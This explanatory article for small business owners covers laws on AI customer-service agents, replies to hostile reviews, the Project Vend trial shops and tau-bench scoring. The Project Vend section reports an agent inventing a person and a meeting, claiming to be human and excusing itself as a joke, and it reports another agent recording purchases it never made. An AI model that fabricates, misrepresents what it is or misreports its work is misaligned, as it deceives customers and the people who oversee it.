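Spain has one of the clearest laws on handing customers over to a person. When parliament approved it in November 2025, the government said companies could not handle customer calls only with answering machines or AI, so that customers could ask for a person. La Moncloa's *Parliament approves the Customer Services Law* (2025) adds that companies must answer 95% of calls in under three minutes on average. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to Cuatrecasas' *Impact of the new Customer Service Act* (2025).

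Most small firms, such as florists, are exempt. The law, published in Spain's official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), covers ordinary consumer businesses only if they, or the group they belong to, had at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million in the previous financial year. But it covers companies of any size that provide certain basic services, including energy, water, post and passenger transport, so a family bus company has to comply. Small cooperatives and non-profits in these sectors get more flexible requirements.

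American rules are narrower or less settled. As introduced in July 2025, the federal Keep Call Centers in America Act would let callers who reach an AI ask for a transfer to a person in the United States. It mainly targeted companies with call centres, but an owner should check any final version for a size threshold. California's AB 578, signed in October 2025, requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when the automated system cannot solve their problem. The law applies to the platforms, so it places no such duty on a restaurant that answers its own phone with an agent.

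Disability law may matter more to a small firm. British businesses of every size must make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, although what is reasonable depends partly on the business's resources. This doesn't give everyone a right to speak to a person, but a customer whose speech the agent cannot understand could reasonably ask to. A shop that already has someone answering the phone would struggle to justify refusing.

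## Replying to hostile reviews: privacy penalties, threats and false accusations

Customers who cannot get help in private sometimes complain in public. Cases from small American medical and dental practices show most clearly what can go wrong when a business replies. People wrote those replies, but an agent could easily make the same mistakes.

### Four practices that answered back

HIPAA is the American law that protects health information held by doctors, dentists and insurers. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it and has acted against at least four small practices over their replies to reviews.

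| Practice | Site | What the replies revealed | Payment or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite Dental Associates, Texas (2019) | Yelp | A patient's last name, treatment plan, insurance and costs | $10,000 |
| Dr. U. Phillip Igbinadolor, North Carolina (2022) | Google | A patient's full name, symptoms, referral and insurance | $50,000 |
| New Vision Dental, California (2022) | Yelp | Patients' full names, visits and insurance | $23,000 |
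| Manasa Health Center, New Jersey (2023) | Google | A patient's mental health diagnosis and treatment | $30,000 |

Dr. Igbinadolor's case is the most extreme. In September 2015, a patient posted a negative Google review under a pseudonym. According to HHS's *Notice of Proposed Determination* (2020), the practice replied the same day and used the patient's full name three times. It described his two visits, the "excruciating pain" that brought him in and his referral for a root canal. It also questioned his intelligence and told him to "Get a life."

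HHS told the practice in August 2016 to take the reply down, but it was still online more than four years later. The practice also refused to hand over financial records, telling HHS, "I will see you in court." It did not ask for a hearing, however, and HHS's *Notice of Final Determination* (2021) confirmed the $50,000 penalty, which the department announced in 2022.

The practice could have paid much less. For a breach through wilful neglect, the minimum penalty at the time was $10,000 if the practice corrected it within 30 days and $50,000 if it did not. The minimum was $100 if the practice did not know about the breach and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. An owner whose agent posts replies that nobody reads would struggle to qualify for the $100 minimum, because reading them is fairly basic diligence. But she can improve her position by removing a bad reply as soon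 as she learns of it.

The other three practices settled. A complaint alleged that New Vision Dental habitually revealed patient information in its replies, sometimes giving the full names of reviewers who had used only Yelp nicknames. In the department's announcement, Melanie Fontes Rainer, who ran the HHS office responsible, called disclosing patient information in such replies "a clear NO" (HHS (2022)). After one patient complained about Manasa, a psychiatric practice, investigators found that it had also disclosed information about three others (HHS (2023)). Elite had revealed several patients' information on its Yelp page, according to a finding quoted in California Dental Association's *Dental practice pays $10K to settle disclosures of patients’ PHI* (2019).

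The settlements also required work that, for a practice with a handful of staff, may have been a bigger burden than the payment. Under its agreement with HHS, New Vision had 30 days to remove every social media post since January 2014 that contained patient information. It also had to notify the patients affected and put a notice on its Yelp page. It then had to write privacy policies for HHS to approve, train all its staff and report to the department for two years. HHS's *Manasa Health Center LLC Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan* has similar terms and requires the owners to take the training too.

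### Why "thank you for your visit" can be a breach

A practice can breach HIPAA without mentioning a diagnosis. A name in a phone book is not protected health information, but according to guidance in Washington State University's *Methods for De-identification of PHI* (2021), it becomes protected when it appears with an indication that the person was treated at a certain clinic. When a clinic replies to a review by thanking the person for coming in, it publicly links their name to treatment there.

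A clinic must protect a patient's privacy even after the patient has described their care in a public review. The American Medical Association's *Are physicians prohibited from responding to online patient reviews?* warns that merely acknowledging the doctor-patient relationship might violate the patient's privacy, even if the patient revealed it first. Doctors may still reply if they leave out the patient's information.

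Many practices don't follow this advice. The HIPAA Journal's *We Reviewed 80,300 Healthcare Review Replies* reports an August 2026 study of Google replies from 2,972 practices in California and the Pacific Northwest. Software flagged 26,147 replies as possible disclosures. The study's reviewers read 9,844 of these and confirmed 7,991, about 81%. From those results, the study estimated that 26% of all the replies disclosed or confirmed patient information. Of the confirmed cases, 58% revealed only that the person was a patient or had visited, 41% gave a clinical detail, and 1% mentioned billing or insurance.

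The author has an interest in finding a problem, because he founded the consulting company behind the study, which helps small businesses with their online reputation. The study did not determine whether any reply was illegal, since a patient might have given permission. The four HHS cases all involved more than confirming that someone was a patient. A clinic that writes "thank you for your visit" is still taking a risk, but probably a much smaller one than Dr. Igbinadolor took.

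### How an agent repeats or adds private details

The study did not try to establish whether people or software wrote the replies, but it does explain how an agent could make such mistakes routinely. If the prompt asks for a warm, personal reply, the model will draw personal details from the review. A patient who writes that her back pain has gone will get a reply saying how pleased the clinic is about her back. A receptionist might occasionally make this mistake, but an agent with that prompt could make it with every patient.

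An agent connected to customer records can also reveal details that the reviewer never posted. It might match a nickname to a booking by date and complaint, then greet the reviewer by her real name, as New Vision did. It might also match the wrong person and publish a stranger's appointment.

The most reliable protection is to give the agent that answers reviews no access to customer records. This works regardless of the prompt, just as leaving a refund tool unconnected does. An owner who uses one agent for both private chats and reviews should ask the vendor whether she can set access separately for each. An American clinic that lets a vendor's software handle patient records will usually also need a business associate agreement, which is a contract with the vendor.

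An agent without the records can still repeat what the review says, so the clinic needs fixed wording. The HIPAA Journal suggests "Thank you for taking the time to share your feedback. We appreciate it." Posting this bland reply under every review will make the clinic look a little robotic, but a patient who wants a real answer can get one by phone, where the clinic can first check who is calling.

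A human check on replies helps only if the person knows the privacy rules. The owner of a physiotherapy clinic may approve "we're glad your knee is better" because it is kind and true, without realizing that it discloses a patient's health information.

### Customer details under EU and UK law

Data protection law in the EU and the UK applies to businesses of every size in almost every trade, including florists and restaurants, which HIPAA does not cover. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version, personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, including what they ordered and when.

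A business needs a legal basis to publish such information. In a review reply, the most plausible basis is its legitimate interest in defending its reputation, which applies only if publishing the detail is necessary and the customer's interests do not outweigh the business's. A florist can usually answer a complaint about a late delivery without describing the order. If she adds that the customer's second bouquet went to a different address, she may reveal a private relationship and do far more harm than the late delivery did.

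Health information needs a further justification. One possible justification is that the person has clearly made the information public, so a British dentist who repeats a detail from a patient's review has a better argument than an American dentist would. But this would not cover a detail the patient left out, or the real name of someone who used a pseudonym. Dentists also owe their patients a professional duty of confidentiality, which is a good reason to use the same bland reply in both countries.

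The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small shop would normally face far less. Customers can also claim compensation, including for distress.

### Threats, intimidation and false accusations

Owners are often less worried about privacy than about getting the review removed. Since October 2024, the United States has had a specific rule on this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adopted it as the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The section on suppressing reviews, 16 CFR 465.7, prohibits four ways of trying to prevent a review or get all or part of it taken down:

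- a legal threat that has no basis in law or no evidence behind it
- a physical threat
- intimidation
- a false public accusation, made in response to a review, by someone who knows it is false or is reckless about whether it is true.

A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). The penalties apply to knowing violations, and reviewers cannot sue under the rule themselves.

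The rule still allows a firm reply. In answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff confirm that an owner may respond publicly, contact the reviewer to fix the problem, and threaten legal action if she has a legitimate basis for it. But they read "intimidation" broadly enough to include abusive messages and character assassination when someone uses them to frighten a reviewer. Dr. Igbinadolor told the patient not to "expose himself to ridicule" long before the rule existed, but if a business posted that reply today to get a review removed, the FTC would have a plausible case.

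An agent should never make a legal threat. It may have seen only the review and a few of the business's documents, so it cannot know whether evidence supports a legal claim. Even an owner with a good claim would want legal advice before announcing it in a reply to a review.

False accusations are harder to analyse because the rule depends on a person's state of mind, and software has no intentions. If an agent falsely accuses a reviewer of being drunk and abusing the staff, a court would probably look at what the owner knew and what they had set the agent up to do. An owner who had told it to be polite and had no reason to expect the accusation might escape a penalty. The defence would be much weaker if the owner had told the agent to push for reviews to be removed and had ignored earlier fabrications. That could well count as recklessness, although the FTC has not published a case on it.

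Recent enforcement gives little guidance on threats against critics. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, but the template's example of misconduct is paying employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a May 2026 complaint about fake positive reviews against Premium Home Service, an alleged sham repair business.

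The staff answers also warn that reputation management firms can be liable for suppressing reviews. A vendor that handles replies for a shop might therefore share liability, but the owner should not count on that to protect her.

### Contract terms that forbid bad reviews

*FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews* (Gennaro, 2025) lists an older law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, among the powers the FTC already had. The Act voids clauses in standard contracts that forbid customers to post honest reviews, charge them for doing so or take over the rights to what they write. A business breaks the law just by offering a contract with such a clause. In 2019, the FTC brought its first cases based solely on the Act, against a heating and air-conditioning firm, a flooring seller and a horse-riding business. The 2026 complaint against Premium Home Service relied on the newer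 rule instead.

The Act matters for agents because they may draw their answers from the business's own documents. An owner who copied her terms from an old template may not know that they ban negative reviews. If the agent has those terms, it may find the clause and tell an unhappy customer that her review will cost her $500. That would be a baseless legal threat, and if the aim was to get the review removed, it could also break the 2024 rule. The owner needs to delete the clause from the contract as well as from the agent's documents.

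### When a reply defames the reviewer

The FTC rule covers accusations intended to suppress a review, while defamation law also covers accusations an owner posts only to defend herself. Broadly, defamation is a false statement of fact, made to other people, that damages someone's reputation. In England, a claimant must show serious harm to reputation, while in the United States a private individual usually has to show that the speaker was at least negligent.

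"We don't agree with this review" is safe because it is an opinion, but the business may have to prove a factual claim such as "This customer tried to leave without paying." A defamation claim also requires the customer to be identifiable, so a reply to a reviewer who uses a nickname is much riskier if it gives her real name.

A false statement about a critic can be expensive. In *Palmer v. KlearGear*, a federal court in Utah awarded $306,750 in 2014 to a couple who had sued an online gift shop for defamation, among other things. The wife had posted a critical review after her husband's order failed to arrive. Several years later, the shop demanded $3,500 under a clause that banned negative comments and reported the unpaid sum to credit agencies as a debt. The shop never defended the case, so the judge did not have to weigh its arguments. The false statement was also made to credit agencies,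 not in a review reply. A false claim on Google that a reviewer owes money would do a different kind of damage, but far more of the reviewer's neighbours might read it.

English law gives some protection to people who answer a public attack, so an owner who honestly defends her business against a review may have a defence even if she gets a fact wrong. She loses it if she acts maliciously or adds accusations unrelated to the review. It is unclear how a court would judge malice when an agent wrote the reply and nobody read it.

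An agent is most likely to defame someone by assuming too much from a failed search. If it finds no booking under a reviewer's name and replies that she has never been a customer, it is in effect calling her a liar. But her husband may have made the booking, or she may have paid cash.

### When an apology counts as an admission

A polite reply can cause legal trouble too. An admission is a statement that the other side can use as evidence against the business that made it. Whether "sorry" counts as one depends on the place:

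- **England and Wales:** under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not *of itself* amount to an admission of negligence. A factual statement next to it, such as "our fridge broke down on Friday", can still be evidence.
- **British Columbia:** the Apology Act goes further and prevents a court from using an apology as evidence of fault, even if the apology accepts the blame.
- **California:** a court cannot use an expression of sympathy to an accident victim as evidence of liability, but it can use a statement of fault. "I'm sorry you were hurt" is safe, but "I'm sorry, it was our fault" is not.

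Many other American states protect apologies only in medical cases, or not at all. An owner whose reviews come from several places should write replies that suit the strictest place's law, expressing sympathy without accepting blame. Her insurer may require this anyway, because liability policies often forbid policyholders to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

Somebody whose birthday cake arrived with the wrong name on it wants the baker to admit the mistake, and a cautious, lawyerly reply will annoy her further. When the error is obvious and the loss is small, the owner should admit it and save the careful wording for complaints involving injuries, illness or large sums.

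### A one-star review alleging food poisoning

Suppose a customer who calls herself "SJ" gives a small restaurant one star and writes that she ate the chicken on Friday, was sick all weekend and has food poisoning. The agent has access to the bookings and the bill. Its draft might look like this:

| Unsafe reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Hi Sarah, thanks for joining us on Friday with Mark." | It reveals her first name and her companion, neither of which she posted. |
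| "We're so sorry our chicken made you ill." | It accepts that the restaurant caused the illness before anyone has investigated. |
| "Nobody else has complained, and our kitchen has a perfect hygiene record." | The agent may have invented both facts. If they are false, the reply misleads other customers. |
| "You did have four cocktails, which may explain it." | It publishes her bill and blames her on the basis of a guess. |
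| "We'll refund your meal and add a £50 voucher if you delete this review." | It makes a commitment that the owner has not approved and offers money to remove what may be an honest review. |
| "Otherwise, you'll hear from our solicitor." | It makes a legal threat without evidence that the review is false. |

Some of these lines are friendly, and a busy owner might approve the first two without much thought. The fifth is less clear-cut than the sixth. FTC staff say that the rule on reviews does not ban paying someone to remove one, but that paying to remove truthful criticism may still be an unfair practice under a broader law.

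Nobody yet knows whether the chicken was to blame. *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, usually takes two to five days to produce symptoms, so customers often blame their most recent meal when an earlier one made them ill. A denial would therefore be as premature as an admission. A safer reply leaves the question open:

| Safe reply | Why it works |
|---|---|
| "Thank you for letting us know." | It responds to the review without confirming who wrote it or whether she visited. |
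| "We're sorry to hear you've been unwell." | It expresses sympathy without accepting blame. |
| "If you still have symptoms, please speak to a doctor or pharmacist." | It puts her health first and does not guess at a diagnosis. |
| "We'd like to look into this. Please call the owner on the number on our website." | It moves the details to a private conversation with someone who can make decisions. |

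The last line is honest only if the owner investigates. The agent should alert her at once, as with any injury from a product, and show her the reply before posting it. She can check Friday's fridge temperatures and deliveries, ask whether any staff were ill, and keep any leftover chicken for testing. She should also look for similar complaints, because the same symptoms at two unrelated tables would make the restaurant a much more likely cause. If she finds any, she should stop serving the dish and call her insurer and the local food safety authority.

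A clinic should not copy this reply, because "We're sorry to hear you've been unwell" repeats a health detail from the review. The bland sentence about feedback is safer for a clinic.

Some readers will take the lack of a denial in the restaurant's reply as a confession. Once the owner has investigated, she can add a fact she can prove, such as the date and result of her latest hygiene inspection, but she should not add anything about the customer.

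### Fake reviews

Some hostile reviews come from people who have never been customers, including competitors, former employees and strangers who have confused two businesses. Publicly accusing a reviewer of lying is risky if the accusation turns out to be wrong, and an agent has no good way to tell whether it is true. The signs FTC staff give for spotting fakes among reviews a business has paid for, such as unusually many reviews in a short time or reviews that describe the wrong product, are useful here too. They give the owner reason to look more closely, but they do not prove that a particular reviewer is lying.

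The owner should report the review to the platform, which can remove it. Arguing in the replies only draws more attention to it. The agent can collect evidence for her, such as screenshots, dates and the names of other businesses that the same account attacked that day. She can submit booking records to the platform only if they are relevant and she has a legal basis for sharing them, and they should not appear in a public reply.

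While she waits, she can post a short reply so that other readers know something is odd. If someone has checked the orders, "We can't match this review to an order. Please contact us so we can look into it" is accurate and accuses nobody. A clinic should leave out this reply as well, because if it publicly denies that some reviewers were patients, readers may conclude that all the others were.

The owner has more control over reviews on her own website. The FTC rule lets her withhold a review that she reasonably believes is fake. But she cannot hide reviews because they are negative and then give the impression that visitors are seeing all or most of them. An agent that sorts reviews by tone and withholds the angry ones as fake would put her in violation of the rule.

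She also should not let an AI tool write glowing reviews to raise her average rating, because reviews from invented customers break another part of the same rule. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that when the FTC announced its warning letters, it also withdrew an earlier order against an AI company over false reviews, finding that the company was not responsible for them. The FTC is therefore more likely to pursue the business that posts such reviews than the company whose tool wrote them.

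### Extortion by review

In an extortion attempt, someone posts or threatens to post bad reviews and demands money to stop. An agent allowed to give refunds or discounts is an easy target because it may treat the demand as an ordinary complaint and offer a voucher. The extortionist then learns that the method works, and more bad reviews may follow.

The agent should therefore stop and hand over to the owner whenever a message links a review to a demand for money. It should not negotiate, apologise or reply in public. The owner should not pay, and she should save the messages, account names and any payment details before they disappear. She can then report the reviews and the demand to the platform, using its extortion form if it has one, and go to the police.

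A customer who writes "refund me or I'll leave one star" may be frustrated about a broken vase rather than attempting extortion, and she may be entitled to the money. If the agent accuses her of blackmail, it could turn a £30 refund into a dispute about defamation. The owner should first decide whether the shop owes the refund and, if it does, pay it without attaching any conditions about the review.

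## How reliably agents keep to a business's rules: a trial shop and benchmark tests

An owner can tell her agent never to offer money for removing a review, but the rule protects her only if the agent obeys it when a customer pushes. Incidents like the 80% discount at the British web shop can't show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the conversations that went well. Better evidence comes from a series of trial shops that AI agents ran for real customers, and from benchmarks, which test many agents on the same tasks.

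### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now an old model. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge and also played the wholesaler, without revealing this to the agent.

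Claudius's prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published version leaves the starting balance blank. Claudius could search the web, email Andon Labs, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

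Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and decided what to tell customers, which is far more authority than a florist would give an agent that answers her WhatsApp messages. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave, so the trial was harsher than a typical month in an ordinary shop.

Claudius refused requests for harmful substances and was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. One employee asked for a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy metal novelty, as a joke. Others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15.

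Employees talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and other customers then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An owner whose agent replies "Understood, I'll stop doing that" should therefore check whether its settings have changed.

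Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. If so, the problem extends beyond the trial shop, because vendors build customer service agents on models with similar training.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo (payment app) account that did not exist. A cap on refunds or discounts would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the agent's message. An owner can avoid it by putting her payment details in fixed text or a payment link that the agent cannot change.

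On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named "Sarah", who did not exist. After a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a meeting with the team that had not taken place, and explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

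Anthropic does not know what triggered this, but notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. We can't tell from one episode in one shop how often an agent will claim to be a person, but it does show that an owner should not rely on the agent alone to tell customers what it is. A permanent label on the chat window would have stayed there whatever Claudius wrote.

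### Stronger models, procedures and a supervisor

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic wrote in December that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Several things had changed at once. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser for checking prices, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links to collect money before ordering. It still could not make purchases without checking with a person, because Anthropic had not connected a way to pay.

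Anthropic counts set procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius's prompt required it to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. The prices it quoted rose and the delivery times lengthened, but both were more realistic. A small shop can easily do the same. If a florist's agent has to check the delivery calendar before promising a Friday delivery, it will disappoint some customers, but it will make fewer promises that the shop can't keep.

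The supervising agent was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, another agent running on the same model, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of a sale. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its CEO.

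An owner who counted only discounts would have thought the supervisor was working well. The two agents had the same blind spots, presumably because they ran on the same model. This is a reason for caution about vendors who advertise a second AI that checks the first, but some checkers can help. The one that Kang, Yu and Hwang tested in *PolicyGuide* improved results by tracking specific required steps, a much narrower job than running a business with good judgment.

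Claudius also remained easy to fool. During a vote on what to call the CEO, an employee said that everyone in their part of the company had voted for one name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. After further manipulation, it announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual CEO. A small business is more likely to meet a customer who says "your colleague already approved my refund". The agent should treat this as a refund request and check with the colleague.

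In another exchange, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The models apparently needed a person to notice a problem that none of their procedures covered.

The improvement on discounts is also less certain than it looks from the figures. Anthropic credits better prompts, but adds that its employees had grown tired of asking for deals and moved on to other tricks. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were a better test because they had not yet lost interest. When Anthropic let them try the system, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls.

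### Shops with rent and staff

By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said he did not think humans could do much better than the vending machine's agent. He gave no figures, and his company sells this kind of autonomy as the future of business. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a more informative trial, in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, a new Andon agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One forged a letter on hotel letterhead saying that senior staff had approved a request. Vendo refused the request, so on this occasion it was harder to fool than Claudius had been.

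Vendo had more trouble with ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. Petersson said the agent is very good with a single task but struggles when people ask for a hundred things at once. A florist's agent could have similar trouble on Valentine's Day, when the florist would have the least time to check it.

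Andon Labs also opened two larger businesses in April 2026. In San Francisco it gave Luna, an agent running on Claude, $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop called Andon Market. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. By September the balance was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate reporter's account of a visit, quoted on Slashdot. When the reporter tried to buy an Olipop soda over the shop's telephone, Luna first told him it did not sell lollipops.

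The other business is a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the early figure was a poor guide to how the café would do. But six months later, the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost as much as the café took or more, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

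These losses are weak evidence of whether agents keep to rules, since a shop with odd stock and high rent can fail under a human manager too. What the agents forgot is more useful evidence. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who explained that once an earlier order drops out of the context window, the agent has no record of having made it. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of an attendance policy that it had written and forgotten (Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

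An agent that answers customers doesn't lose the owner's standing rules in this way, because the software puts the owner's prompt in front of every new message. But it can lose track of its own earlier promises. If it told a customer on Tuesday that she could return a vase without a receipt, it may refuse her on Friday unless the software has saved the conversation and supplies it again. In that case, the customer may have a screenshot of a promise that the agent has no record of.

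### How tau-bench tests a written policy

A trial shop produces useful anecdotes but few measurements, because no two customers ask for the same thing. Benchmarks solve this by repeating identical requests. The best-known one for customer service is *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents.

The benchmark simulates an online shop and an airline. The shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent gets a written policy and 15 tools for looking up or changing records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

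In one task, a customer called "Mei Davis" wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. Her instructions are to choose whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also described as in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent has to find the order, notice the restriction, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures, and process only the return.

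A program then scores the conversation:

score = (database correct: 0 or 1) × (required information given: 0 or 1)

The agent gets a point only if the final database matches the single correct outcome and its messages contain both amounts. There is no partial credit. Scoring is fast and objective because nobody has to judge whether a reply was helpful.

Some rules in the benchmark are permissions and others are only instructions. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the software rejects it. But the software doesn't check how many free bags an airline passenger is entitled to, so the agent has to read the policy and enter the right number. A small business's agent also works under both kinds of rules. Because the software enforces some of the rules in the benchmark, a high score doesn't mean it would be safe to remove the hard limits.

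The scoring can also pass an agent that breaks the rules, which matters a great deal for businesses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still get the point. An agent could also pass after making an unauthorised promise. Suppose it gave Mei both amounts and returned the bottle, then added that the shop would send her a free chair next week. It would pass because the database would be correct and its reply would include the required figures, but the shop would have to deal with the promise.

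A later version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Ray and colleagues, 2025), adds a mobile phone company whose customers have tools of their own. The agent cannot fix a customer's phone directly, so it has to explain what to do and work out from the customer's answers whether it has been done. Barres, Ray and colleagues found that agents did much worse when they had to guide a person than when they could do everything themselves. *DuplexWorld* (2026) puts the drop at 18 to 25 percentage points. A plumber's agent faces this problem when it tells a caller with a burst pipe how to turn off the water.

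The latest release of tau²-bench includes more than 75 corrections to the airline and shop tasks, and adds voice tests and tests of banking knowledge, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026). Tau-Voice, a separate 278-task test of spoken conversations, is closer to an AI receptionist's job than anything in the original benchmark.

### Succeeding every time

Most scores measure how often an agent completes a task in a single attempt. This can mislead a business, because an agent that usually applies the refund policy correctly will sometimes treat two customers with the same request differently, and they may eventually find out.

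Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k". It is the chance that an agent succeeds in *all* k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So an agent that handles a request correctly 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of handling all eight of eight identical requests correctly. The 42% that Kang and colleagues measured for GPT 5.4 was likewise the rate of success on all of four attempts.

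A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that *at least one* of the attempts succeeds. With the same agent and eight attempts, it would be 99.999999%. This measure suits programming, where a developer can run the software several times and keep the version that works. It doesn't suit a florist, whose customers see the agent's wrong replies as well as its right ones. If a vendor quotes her a pass rate, she should ask which measure it is.

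Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task more often than they need to. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark's result is the average of these estimates across all its tasks.

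The 0.9⁸ calculation assumes that every task is equally hard, which is rarely true. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts in the simulated shop. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them. It actually did so on about 25%, so it must have handled some tasks almost perfectly and failed others nearly every time.

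This is encouraging for an owner who tests her agent. If its errors are concentrated in a few kinds of request, such as exchanges that involve two orders, she can find them in an afternoon and have the agent pass those requests to her. Errors spread randomly across requests are much harder to find, and there is no obvious kind of request for her to take over.

### Scores in 2026

The scores of 2024 are now history. These are among the highest and lowest that public lists gave for recent models during 2026:

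| Model | Test | Score | List and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Shop tasks | 91.9% | AnotherWrapper, August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shop tasks | 91.7% | AnotherWrapper, August |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tau-bench, set-up not recorded | 89.2% | LLM Reference, May |
| Step-3.5-Flash | Tau-bench | 88.2% | Steel, April |
| GLM-5 | Tau-bench overall, GPT-5.2 as customer | 63.2% | Steel, April |
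| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tau-bench overall, GPT-5.2 as customer | 62.9% | Steel, April |

AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* and Steel's *tau bench* all collect results that others have published. The tests differ in which tasks they include and which model plays the customer, so the rows are not directly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 25 points lower than Step-3.5-Flash in the table, but the gap may reflect a harder test more than a weaker model.

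The benchmark itself also has problems. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the test to Japanese, reports that even after revisions the benchmark contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer, and that its method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. In December 2025, Princeton University withdrew one agent's results from its leaderboard because the agent's instructions included examples from the test (Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*). The same group now also publishes results on a cleaned set of airline tasks, where it rates agents separately for accuracy, consistency, predictability, robustness and safety (Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*). An owner would learn more from the consistency rating than from a more precise accuracy score.

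Even at the best score, 91.9%, an agent fails about one shop task in twelve. If that is the success rate for single attempts, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is between 51%, if failures are spread evenly, and 92%, if it always fails the same tasks. Some failures will be harmless, such as a wrongly refused exchange that the owner can put right the next day, but the score counts them the same as a refund to the wrong person.

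### Keeping customer records confidential

Tau-bench mainly measures whether an agent does what a customer is entitled to, and is not designed to test whether it keeps one customer's details from another. CRMArena-Pro, which Huang and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published in 2025, tests this. It gives agents the records of a simulated company and 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotes. It also includes requests for private customer information, internal business data or confidential company knowledge, which the agent should refuse.

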